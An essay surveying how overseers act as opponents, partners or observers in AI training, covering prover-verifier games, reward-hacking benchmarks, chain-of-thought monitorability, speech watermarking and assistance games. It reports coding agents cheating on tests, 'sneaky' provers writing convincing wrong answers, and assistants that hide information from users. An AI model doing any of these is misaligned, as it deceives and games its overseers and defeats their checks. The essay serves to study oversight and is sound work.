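# Cooperative and Adversarial Roles for the Overseer in AI Training

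## What does it mean for an overseer to be an opponent, a partner or an observer?

In much of AI training, a model produces an output, such as an answer, a program or a second of synthetic speech. An overseer judges the output, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make outputs that are judged good more likely. The overseer can be a person, a detector that separates real recordings from fake ones, or another model. Its judgment of an output, which may be a score, a verdict or an alarm, is called the oversight signal. The number that drives the adjustment is called the reward. Developers choose whether and how the oversight signal affects the reward. They can reward the model for helping the overseer, reward it for beating the overseer, or leave the signal out of the reward.

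*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a student model that solves school mathematics problems and a smaller, weaker model that checks its work, both built from models in OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The student writes out its steps and a final answer. The checker reads the problem and the solution and returns a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The problems come from a collection with known answers, so an ordinary program can compare the student's final answer with the true one. The true answer, which is known independently of the checker, is called the ground truth.

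Nobody has an answer key for a new proof or a large piece of software, and the people who have to check such work may be less capable than the model that wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues used the small model as a stand-in for those people. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) is motivated by the same concern. Using easy problems that have an answer key makes it possible to find out whether a checker can be trusted on problems without one.

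### One task, three rewards

Suppose a student has to find the price of twelve pencils when three cost 2 dollars. The right answer is 8 dollars, but the student writes 24 with a plausible derivation, and the checker gives it a score of 0.9. We can measure the checker's error as the squared difference between its score and the correct score, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error here is 0.81, but it would have been 0.01 if the student had written 8 and received the same score. Training the checker means reducing this error, regardless of the student's reward.

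If the student's reward rises with the checker's error, the checker is an opponent, and the student learns to write mistakes that the checker accepts. If the reward rises as the error falls, the checker is a partner, and the student gains by making its right answers look right and leaving its mistakes visible. If the reward comes from the answer key alone and the checker's scores have no effect on the student, the checker is an observer.

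The names opponent, partner and observer are adapted from *Collaborative Watermarking for Adversarial Speech Synthesis* (Juvela and Wang, 2024). That paper calls a detector of synthetic speech a Discriminator, Collaborator or Observer, depending on whether the speech generator is trained against the detector, trained to help it, or trained without its feedback. In all three roles, the detector minimises the same squared gap as the checker above. For the Observer, the programmers cut the connection through which the detector's error would have adjusted the generator. A follow-up paper, *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (Juvela and Wang, 2024), assigns the role by the generator's objective relative to the detector.

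An overseer's role depends not only on the overseer but also on how the students whose work it reads earn their rewards. Two checkers with the same design and training objective can deserve very different amounts of trust if their students earn rewards in different ways.

Developers very often use the checker's score as the reward, an arrangement that fits none of the roles neatly. When the student can solve a problem, the checker works much like a partner, since a clear and correct solution is a good way to earn approval. But if the student can't solve the problem, it can earn a high reward only with a wrong answer that passes, so the checker becomes an opponent even though nobody intended that.

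### Reward hacking and chain of thought

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. Examples include a student that writes persuasive wrong answers that a checker approves, and a coding model that finds the expected test results and copies them into its program. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, attributes reward hacking to what the measured objective leaves out. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) traces its treatment as a practical safety problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, and a formal definition to Skalse and colleagues in 2022. It also describes ImpossibleBench, a fairly direct measure of the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule.

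Exploit rates depend heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested models that use software tools, recorded rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the sibling model that had not gone through the same reinforcement learning (training by reward). The comparison suggests that reward training encouraged the search for exploits, but it covers only one model family.

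*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) reported on eight coding models, each run three times on each of twenty tasks. At least one model attempted reward hacking on all but two of the tasks. More models tended to attempt it on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, as one would expect if cheating helps most where honest work fails. Recent Claude models no longer showed the problems that users had reported in earlier ones. The counts also involve some judgement, since one flagged pattern, which appeared for every model on one task, looks more like ordinary engineering than cheating.

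In one of these runs the researchers could read the cheat taking shape. The model wrote that benchmarks usually copy a code repository as it stood before the repair, and that the repair might still be sitting in the repository's stored data. Such text is a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. For the student it is the working that leads to 8 or to 24. An overseer who can see it has more to go on than the answer, and how well a reader of it can predict or detect the model's behaviour is its monitorability. (AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the word more widely, to cover evidence from a system's actions and outputs too.)

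A model's written reasoning may not be a true account of how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models relied on a hint in the question without mentioning it. It also cites work finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it out to succeed. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer on a hard problem than on an easy one, where the model may have had the answer before writing anything.

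### Where the opposition lies

Researchers call several quite different methods adversarial. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the contest is between the model and its overseer. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator G, which turns random noise z into a fake sample G(z), together with a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two pull one quantity in opposite directions:

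V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample and E means the average. The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real samples, and the second is high when it rejects fakes. Training moves the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters. In theory, training ends with perfect fakes and a discriminator that gives every sample a probability of one half. This is a good outcome for anyone who wants realistic pictures, but the overseer can no longer tell real samples from fakes.

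Like the student in the mixed case above, the generator is rewarded when its output is approved. But everything the generator makes is fake, so every approval is a mistake by the discriminator, and the two are completely opposed.

In debate, two models oppose each other and the overseer acts as a judge who opposes neither. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a scheme in which one copy of the student might defend the answer 8 and another the answer 24. They take turns attacking each other's working until the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so a debater can gain from a misjudgement, but its rival loses exactly as much and is rewarded for exposing the error.

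In red-teaming, an attacker working for the overseer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. For the student, such an input might be a pencil problem with a misleading instruction hidden in the wording. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a typical loop. An attacker model receives a goal in plain language and writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge model grades the reply against a rubric. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that a developer trained by self-play against its own models. The attacker and the model are opponents here, but both depend on a judge that can be wrong.

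The prover-verifier game, the method behind the running example, mixes the roles. Kirchner and colleagues told the same student model to be "helpful" on some attempts and "sneaky" on others. Helpful attempts earned reward for being correct and convincing, while sneaky attempts earned it for being incorrect and convincing. The checker was therefore a partner on helpful attempts and an opponent on sneaky ones. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which they built on, says the game differs from debate because it has a single prover, with no rival to answer it.

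| Method | Who opposes whom | Overseer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | Generator against discriminator | Opponent |
| Debate | One debater against the other | Judge between them, opponent of neither |
| Red-teaming | Attacker against model | On the attacker's side, with a judge grading the replies |
| Prover-verifier game | Sneaky prover against verifier | Opponent of the sneaky prover, partner of the helpful one |
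| Collaborative watermarking | Generator against a separate discriminator | The watermark detector is a partner |
| Monitoring outside the reward | Nobody | Observer |

### Five tests of an oversight signal

An overseer is complete if it accepts the correct answers that an honest model gives. A checker that rejects the student's correct answer of 8 because the working was unusual is not complete. Kirchner and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the student must always be right and the checker must always accept. Kim and Lee object that a realistic model gets some problems wrong while giving sound, checkable proofs on others. They require only that the checker accept the student's answer whenever it is correct, which has the advantage of holding the checker responsible only for its own mistakes.

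An overseer that accepted every answer would meet that requirement, so it also needs soundness, which means rejecting incorrect answers, including those written to convince it. The two papers also define soundness differently. Kirchner and colleagues require the checker to withstand any deceptive prover from the same class of models as the honest one. Kim and Lee require it to reject every possible wrong solution, whatever its source. No neural network meets either standard exactly, so in their experiments Kirchner and colleagues looked for a low rate of false acceptance under a limited set of attacks. Measured soundness therefore depends on which attacks were tried, and a checker can look sound because those attacks were weak.

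A signal can pass both of these tests and still be useless to people. A student and checker trained as partners might settle on a phrase that marks right answers. This private code could make the checker's scores excellent while teaching a human reader nothing about the mathematics. Readability to people therefore needs its own test. Kirchner and colleagues use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can tell whether an output is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly, to mean whether a person can follow the reasoning, right or wrong. The paper pairs legibility with coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same output. For example, reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know can have full coverage but no legibility.

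The five reasoning models that Emmons and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged at least 97% on legibility and 95% on coverage for hard problems that the models had solved. However, a language model did the grading, and the researchers say the scores describe how models write by default. The scores give no assurance about a model that is trying to evade its reader.

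A signal that works today may also stop working after further training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list several things that can weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and what it does: training that compresses the reasoning, training against a monitor, and training on synthetic documents. They also found a partial remedy in an extra training stage, which strengthened the statistical link between reasoning and output. In three models with deliberately damaged reasoning, it restored most or all of the lost monitorability.

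The wider trend is toward models that are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors rely on are already weakening. Training a model to support its overseers may not solve the problem. The specialists interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether the resulting honesty or openness would carry over from training to real use.

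The fifth test is whether the signal can still serve as an independent check after training. If the student was rewarded with the checker's score, a high score afterwards is weak evidence that it learned mathematics, because it could have learned to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead. The usual safeguard is a held-out detector, which developers keep out of training and use only to examine the finished model. A held-out detector can still fail. Juvela and Wang tested ready-made speech detectors that had not been used to train their generator, and the detectors did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that what the generator learned in order to fool its own discriminator also fooled the other detectors.

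## What happens to a detector when the generator fights it, ignores it or helps it?

Speech synthesis suits a comparison of the three roles because each clip is known to be either generated by a program or spoken by a person. The detector also has the same task in all three roles, learning to give real recordings high scores and generated ones low scores. Its best possible performance depends on how much the two kinds of clip differ, and the generator's training largely determines that difference.

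### The best possible detector

The theory behind generative adversarial networks gives an exact limit on what a detector can achieve. Hold the generator fixed, and write p_real(x) for how often a clip x turns up among real recordings and p_gen(x) for how often it turns up among generated ones. The discriminator can choose its score D for each clip separately. The best discriminator therefore maximises, clip by clip, that clip's contribution to the quantity V from the GAN game:

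p_real log D + p_gen log(1 − D)

Raising D slightly adds to the first term at the rate p_real / D and takes away from the second at the rate p_gen / (1 − D). The maximum lies where the two rates are equal, which gives

D = p_real / (p_real + p_gen)

An ideal discriminator's output for a clip x is the fraction of clips like x that would be real in an equal mix of real and generated clips. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that the discriminator has no direct access to how often such clips occur in either group. It has to learn the comparison from examples.

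Suppose that 80% of real clips have an audible breath before the first word, that only 50% of generated clips do, and that the detector has no other evidence. A clip with a breath should score 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. A clip without one should score 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. Both scores are weak evidence of whether a clip is real. A generator that earns reward for high scores will learn to add breaths. Once 80% of its clips have one, both scores become 0.5 and the detector can no longer use breaths to distinguish real clips from generated ones.

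Goodfellow and colleagues proved in general that, against the best discriminator, the generator does best when its samples have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Every score is then ½, and V equals log ½ + log ½, or −log 4 (about −1.39). Any mismatch raises V by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. At this equilibrium ½ is the correct score, so a larger detector or one with more training data would do no better.

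Real GANs stop short of that point. The proof assumes networks that can represent any function and a discriminator that reaches its optimum before each generator update. Trained generators leave traces in their output, and Juvela and Wang cite detectors that catch some unfamiliar deepfakes in benchmark collections with error rates below 5%. Many of these detectors also pick up on accidental features of their training data and do badly on recordings from other sources.

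A helpful generator could drop the breaths altogether. By the same formula, a clip with a breath would then score 1 and a clip without one would score 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 0.17. But the fifth of real clips that have no breath would still look suspicious, and listeners might notice the change. A better plan is to add a watermark, a faint pattern that no real recording contains. Clips with the watermark would score 0 and all others would score 1. The watermark carries only the information that the clip is synthetic.

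### One generator, two detectors

Juvela and Wang trained a generator alongside both a discriminator and a separate watermark detector. The generator was HiFi-GAN, a vocoder, which turns a mel-spectrogram into a sound wave. A mel-spectrogram charts how much energy a voice has in each frequency band over time. In a full text-to-speech system, another model would produce the mel-spectrogram, but Juvela and Wang computed it from real recordings, so every generated clip had a real counterpart.

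The discriminator and the watermark detector minimise errors of the same form:

E[(D(x_real) − 1)² + D(x_gen)²]

Replacing the logarithms of the original GAN with squares doesn't change the ideal scores, because minimising p_real (D − 1)² + p_gen D² gives the same ratio. The breath detector's error is 0.45. It rises to 0.50 when the generator matches the real breath rate, and a perfect watermark would reduce it to 0.

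HiFi-GAN's standard recipe trains the generator to minimise three terms. The adversarial term, (D(x_gen) − 1)², is small when the discriminator scores a generated clip near 1. The feature-matching term compares the discriminator's internal activations on the generated and real clips. The third term compares the two clips' mel-spectrograms, which keeps the output close to the recording it should reproduce. The watermark detector's error is added as another term if the detector is a collaborator, but not if it is an observer.

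The detector influences the generator through the gradient. For every adjustable weight in a network, the gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and each training step adjusts the weights to lower the error. The software computes the gradient by working backwards from the detector's score, through the detector, to the sound wave. In collaborator mode, the calculation continues into the generator and measures how each of its weights affected the score. In observer mode, the programmers detach the gradient at the sound wave, so the software treats the generated clip as a fixed recording. The detector still learns from the clip, but its score doesn't change the generator's weights.

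This connects the generator to the detector much more closely than a reward would. A language model that learns from a checker's score receives one number for each answer, while the collaborating generator receives detailed information, calculated through the detector's weights, about which changes to the wave would have moved the score.

A collaborating generator must produce clips that each score near 1 on the discriminator and near 0 on the watermark detector. An ideal discriminator would make this impossible, since it would also pick up the watermark and give the clip a lower score. The scheme works only because real networks are sensitive to different features, so the detector can pick up a watermark that the discriminator doesn't.

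The observer role in this system is also not entirely neutral. The generator receives the discriminator's scores, though not the observer's, so the observer has to judge clips from a generator that is learning to fool another network with the same job.

### Error rates on clean and distorted speech

A detector scores each clip and labels it fake if the score falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real clips as fake. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector mislabels the same percentage of real clips as of fakes. It is 0% for a perfect detector and 50% for coin-flipping. A rate well above 50% means that the detector tends to score fakes higher than real recordings.

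The equal error rate makes detectors easy to compare but can make them look better than they would be in use. At a rate of 1.61%, a detector screening 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, would catch about 98 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 159 real recordings. The threshold also comes from the test data, separately for each condition, whereas someone using the detector would have to set it in advance.

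Juvela and Wang used a corpus of English speech with different speakers in the training and test sets. They tried two baseline detectors from ASVspoof 2021, a public competition in detecting fake speech. LFCC-LCNN takes a hand-designed summary of a clip's frequencies as input, and RawNet takes the raw waveform. The table shows the equal error rates when detector and generator trained together. "Augmented" means the clips were stretched and mixed with noise during training.

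| Detector and training | Role | Clean | Stretched | Noisy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC-LCNN | Collaborator | 1.61% | 2.95% | 34.66% | 42.90% |
| LFCC-LCNN | Observer | 3.46% | 5.13% | 37.87% | 46.20% |
| RawNet | Collaborator | 0.12% | 43.25% | 44.33% | 48.62% |
| RawNet | Observer | 0.34% | 17.86% | 35.35% | 49.65% |
| LFCC-LCNN, augmented | Collaborator | 1.05% | 1.38% | 15.25% | 34.94% |
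| LFCC-LCNN, augmented | Observer | 3.73% | 4.24% | 27.72% | 41.35% |
| RawNet, augmented | Collaborator | 1.36% | 2.33% | 4.03% | 54.10% |
| RawNet, augmented | Observer | 3.72% | 4.87% | 13.31% | 46.48% |

On clean audio, the collaborator made fewer than half as many errors as the observer in every pairing. Across all conditions it did better in thirteen of the sixteen comparisons, which doesn't support the paper's claim that collaborative training "consistently outperforms" observer training across detectors, augmentation and test conditions. Two of the three exceptions are large, and both involve the RawNet collaborator trained without augmentation. It had the best clean score in the table, but its error was 43.25% on stretched speech, against the observer's 17.86%, and 44.33% on noisy speech, against 35.35%.

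The generator and RawNet probably converged on a mark in the fine detail of the wave. Training did not favor a sturdier mark, and a change of speed of up to 10% was enough to scramble this one. The observer had no such mark to detect, so it relied on flaws left by the vocoder, some of which survived the change of speed. A collaborator that does better than a passive detector under training conditions can therefore do worse once those conditions change.

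Augmentation fixed most of this. During training, the researchers changed the speed of each batch by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and added background noise at a fixed level. Both operations are differentiable, so the gradient could pass through them and the generator could learn which marks survived. RawNet's collaborator error fell from 43.25% to 2.33% on stretched speech and from 44.33% to 4.03% on noisy speech, even though the test noises were new to it. However, its error on clean speech rose from 0.12% to 1.36%.

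The augmented RawNet collaborator still failed when stretching and noise were combined. Its error rate was 54.10%, worse than chance and worse than the observer's 46.48%. Juvela and Wang acknowledge that the combination remains hard even for detectors trained on it, but they don't explain why a mark that survives each distortion separately fails under both.

Older watermarks are fragile too. The researchers also tested spectral patchwork, a hand-designed method that makes some frequency bands slightly louder and others slightly quieter, then compares their averages. It failed 0.21% of the time on clean speech, 32.65% on stretched speech and 85.29% on noisy speech. These figures aren't directly comparable because they count failures to read the watermark's 128-bit message.

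### Frozen detectors and the listening test

When the generator and detector train together, a lower error could come from either one's learning. To isolate the generator's learning, Juvela and Wang ran a second set of experiments with versions of the same detectors that had already been trained on other speech, and kept them frozen while the generator trained. These are the ready-made detectors mentioned earlier. As observers, they did little better than chance, with errors on clean clips of 49.47% for LFCC-LCNN and 47.76% for RawNet.

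As collaborators, the same frozen detectors had error rates of 17.73% and 10.64%. The improvement came from the generator, since the detectors were no longer learning. It had learned to add sounds to its speech that an existing detector already classified as fake. These marks were weaker than the jointly learned ones, and noise pushed the error rates back up to 42.13% and 28.32%. Adding stretching and noise during training made the results worse with these frozen detectors, raising their error rates on clean audio to 32.83% and 45.91%. Presumably the generator couldn't learn a mark that was both robust and recognisable to a fixed detector.

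To check whether listeners could hear the watermark, the researchers also asked 35 people to rate clips for naturalness from 1 to 5. Natural recordings averaged 4.13 and the ordinary HiFi-GAN 3.54. The collaborative versions ranged from 3.38 to 3.67, and none of the differences between vocoded systems was statistically significant. This is decent evidence against a large loss of quality, but the margins of error, between 0.12 and 0.17 points, are too wide to rule out a small one. The vocoders were also trained for only about 110,000 steps, against 2.5 million in the original HiFi-GAN work. The watermark could be easier to hear in a more fully trained vocoder, which would have fewer other flaws to mask it.

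### Surviving compression

Almost all audio on the internet passes through a codec, a program such as MP3 that shrinks a file by discarding detail that people barely hear. That is a serious threat to a watermark, which has to live in detail that people barely hear. Codecs also block the gradient, because they involve steps such as rounding that have no useful slope. In their follow-up paper, Juvela and Wang got round this with a device called the straight-through estimator. If x is the generator's wave and x̂ the same wave after compression, the detector receives

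x̂ + x − ⌊x⌋

where the brackets mark a copy of x that the gradient can't enter. Numerically, x and its copy cancel, so the detector hears the compressed clip. When the software works backwards, the gradient passes to x as though the codec were not there. The result is only an approximation, but it gives the generator something to learn from.

For these experiments the researchers used a newer detector, AASIST, and started from already trained models. They tested each finished system on uncompressed speech and on a range of codecs and bitrates (a lower bitrate means heavier compression), including Vorbis, which they had kept out of training. The errors below are pooled over all these conditions.

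| Compression used in training | Observer | Collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.57% | 16.38% |
| DAC, a neural codec, at 8 kbps | 19.07% | 9.12% |
| MP3 and Opus at 16 kbps | 33.87% | 4.20% |
| MP3 and Opus at 32 kbps | 21.53% | 17.81% |
| MP3 and Opus at 64 kbps | 24.76% | 31.79% |
| MP3 and Opus at 128 kbps | 26.35% | 13.81% |
| MP3 and Opus at all four bitrates | 20.76% | 6.43% |

The collaborator outperformed the observer in six of the seven settings. The widest gap, at 16 kbps, overstates the benefit, because the observer trained there was a poor detector even on uncompressed speech, with an error of 33.16%. It is fairer to compare the best observer, at 19.07%, with the best collaborator, at 4.20%, and the difference is still large. The comparison is imperfect, because collaborators became unstable at the observers' learning rate and Juvela and Wang trained them at a tenth of it.

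The collaborating detector had an error of 0.17% on uncompressed speech, but 89.91% on Opus at 16 kbps. Heavy compression had reversed the signal, so the detector took most watermarked clips for real and most real ones for fake. Reversing its verdicts would have cut that error to about 10%. But on MP3 and Opus at 64 kbps or more, where its errors stayed below 0.4%, reversing them would make almost every verdict wrong. A user would therefore need to know which codecs a file had been through to decide whether to reverse the verdict.

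Robustness carried over to unfamiliar codecs in the better settings. The collaborator trained on all four bitrates had errors between 4.98% and 12.07% on Vorbis, compared with 23.61% to 35.93% for the matching observer. Training with the neural codec alone also helped against most conventional codecs, although the error on Opus at 16 kbps was still 31.73%.

Training at 16 kbps gave the most robust detection, but the 20 listeners in a second listening test rated its sound the worst. Training on all bitrates gave a similar result. Juvela and Wang's explanation is that the generator has no information about which channel a clip will pass through, so its mark has to survive the worst case. A mark that survives heavy compression has to be in the part of the sound that a codec keeps, which is roughly the part that people hear.

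### What a watermark certifies

A detected watermark is evidence that a participating generator produced or processed the clip. A missing watermark proves very little, because the clip could be a real recording, the output of a generator that wasn't trained to add the mark, or a marked clip degraded by too much noise. Juvela and Wang say that the method is useful only where the people running a generator have an incentive to mark its output, and that security-critical uses still need detectors built for hostile conditions. A bank checking a caller's voice, for example, can't assume that a fraudster's software marks its output.

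Attackers who want to remove a mark also have better tools than MP3 compression. In *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech*, Pal, Juvela and colleagues report that audio watermarks frequently fail when a clip passes through modern neural processing. They class watermarking as a measure for non-adversarial settings. Training the mark into the generator does have one advantage over adding it afterwards. When developers release their code, anyone can delete a separate watermarking step, but a learned mark is part of the generator's weights.

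Until this year, developers could largely choose whether to take part, and some had reasons not to. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI scrapped an earlier watermarking plan after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use it less. The European Union now requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. It exempts source code, very short strings, standard editing and output that only machines will read.

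Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, and the European Commission published the final version in June. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code's section for providers.

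Engineers designed the text watermark that Anthropic adopted to comply, and it involves no contest or collaboration in training. The speech generator and its detector, by contrast, had to learn their private code. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks among them at random. The watermark replaces the random numbers used for this choice with ones computed from a secret key and the last few words. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a passage match it.

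Watermarking works only where the model can choose between wordings. If the correct price of twelve pencils is 8 dollars, the model must give that figure, and only the wording around it can carry the mark. Short or purely factual passages may therefore contain too little of the mark to detect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarking lowers quality only in very short texts. By her account, the drafters settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussing it with the major providers.

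Nineteen Claude models supported the text watermark by early December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The mark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a user changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other approved organisations. A positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text; it may have translated or heavily edited a person's work. Paraphrasing can remove the mark. Other developers hold different keys and may use different methods, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the text.

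## What can go wrong when the model and the overseer share a goal?

The collaborating speech generator learned to leave a mark that only its detector could read. That suits a watermark, but a person overseeing an AI system needs information that people can understand. A shared goal may not ensure that the model provides it, even though a model that gains only when its overseer gains would seem to have no reason to hide anything. The formal version of this argument is good, but it leaves more room for problems than one might expect.

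### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward at every step:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these as it watches what the person does. Researchers now call this an assistance game. The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either.

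In one example, the person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that they prefer paperclips and would probably make 90, worth 46.80. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that takes this to mean they value the two almost equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

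The lesson works only if the robot interprets the person's choice that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as the one that would do best if the two players coordinated perfectly beforehand, and they leave how to coordinate to later work. The shared reward also depends on how well things turn out for the person, not on how accurately the person judges the robot's work, so helping the person judge raises the reward only when it leads to a better outcome.

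### Choosing when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a cooperative game to study when a person should step in. At each step, a frozen, trained system proposes an action. The AI player chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", and at the same moment the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three cases, the action goes ahead. The person therefore can't stop an AI that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would make an AI defer voluntarily.

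Their safety guarantee is that if the AI gains by switching from ask to play in some situation, the person can't lose by it. This needs two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives: when either player alone changes strategy, the change in that player's expected reward equals the change in Φ. The two expected rewards then take the form

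V_AI = Φ + U_AI and V_H = Φ + U_H

where no player's own strategy affects their own U. The AI's strategy can still affect the person's U_H, so Overman and Bayati add an "ask-burden" assumption, that U_H doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. The proof is then short. If the switch raises V_AI, it must have raised Φ, because U_AI stayed the same. Since U_H didn't fall, V_H can't have fallen either.

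The ask-burden assumption is strong because it rules out a person who gets some separate benefit from being asked, such as staying familiar with what the system is doing. Giving both players the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the guarantee nearly tautological, because V_AI and V_H are then equal. The difficult part is then writing the reward. The paper's reward penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing, so somebody has to be able to specify which actions are unsafe.

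Small differences between the players' rewards can also add up. If each player's reward differs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the person's loss can be as large as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 400κ. A difference of 0.1 per step, equal to the penalty for asking once in the paper's grid-world experiment, would allow a loss of up to 40, compared with the experiment's penalty of 50 for an unsafe action.

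In that experiment, the frozen system had learned a route before the researchers placed lava across it. The overseer could recognise danger but knew nothing about the task, so it chose a safe move at random. The players learned to ask and oversee near the lava. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and each player's rate of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%. Overman and Bayati also used 144 office-assistant scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with a language model playing the human. The results are decent evidence that two models can learn when to check with each other, but little evidence of how a busy person would behave.

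### An assistant that hides things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. One of its examples supports the case for partnership. An assistant tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that keeps no logs, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment loses 0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs it only after a success, and the average gain is 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. Earlier work cited in the paper found that training on human approval can reward a model for hiding error messages.

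In another example, an assistant with exactly the right goal does better by hiding true information from the person. The person has asked for a list of CUDA versions and needs one that is compatible with the other software on the machine. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. Its best strategy is to remove every incompatible version, so that whatever the person picks will work.

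Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world, for example by deleting lines from a full list.

Despite appearances, this is consistent with a classic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, because the short list carries extra information for someone who knows the assistant's strategy: every version on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies without interference, provided we judge the assistant's whole strategy rather than its individual actions. They also prove that the assistant has no need to hide anything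 if it can exchange unlimited messages with the person without any time or effort. Real messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them, so the researchers expect the problem to matter in practice even for assistants that can write to their users.

These results assume that the person plays optimally. If the person simply picks whatever looks best, the assistant may have reason to go further. Suppose it needs to learn whether the person prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but both computers on offer have ordinary processors. It can make one look like a graphics machine and watch which one the person chooses. Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. I doubt this would comfort a user who took the screen at face value. Letting the person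 state their preferences directly removes the assistant's incentive to interfere.

An assistant can also gain by making a decision easier. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option, which is worth 4 on average. In a standard model of imperfect choice, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, the person chooses correctly about 98% of the time and gains 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for a slightly lower average of 3.86.

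None of these assistants does any harm, but they are hard to audit, because a log of an assistant deleting lines looks much the same whether the lines were incompatible versions or evidence of its own mistakes. A simple rule against hiding information would restrict a well-meaning assistant only slightly and make its logs far easier to interpret.

### Explanations that only the partner can read

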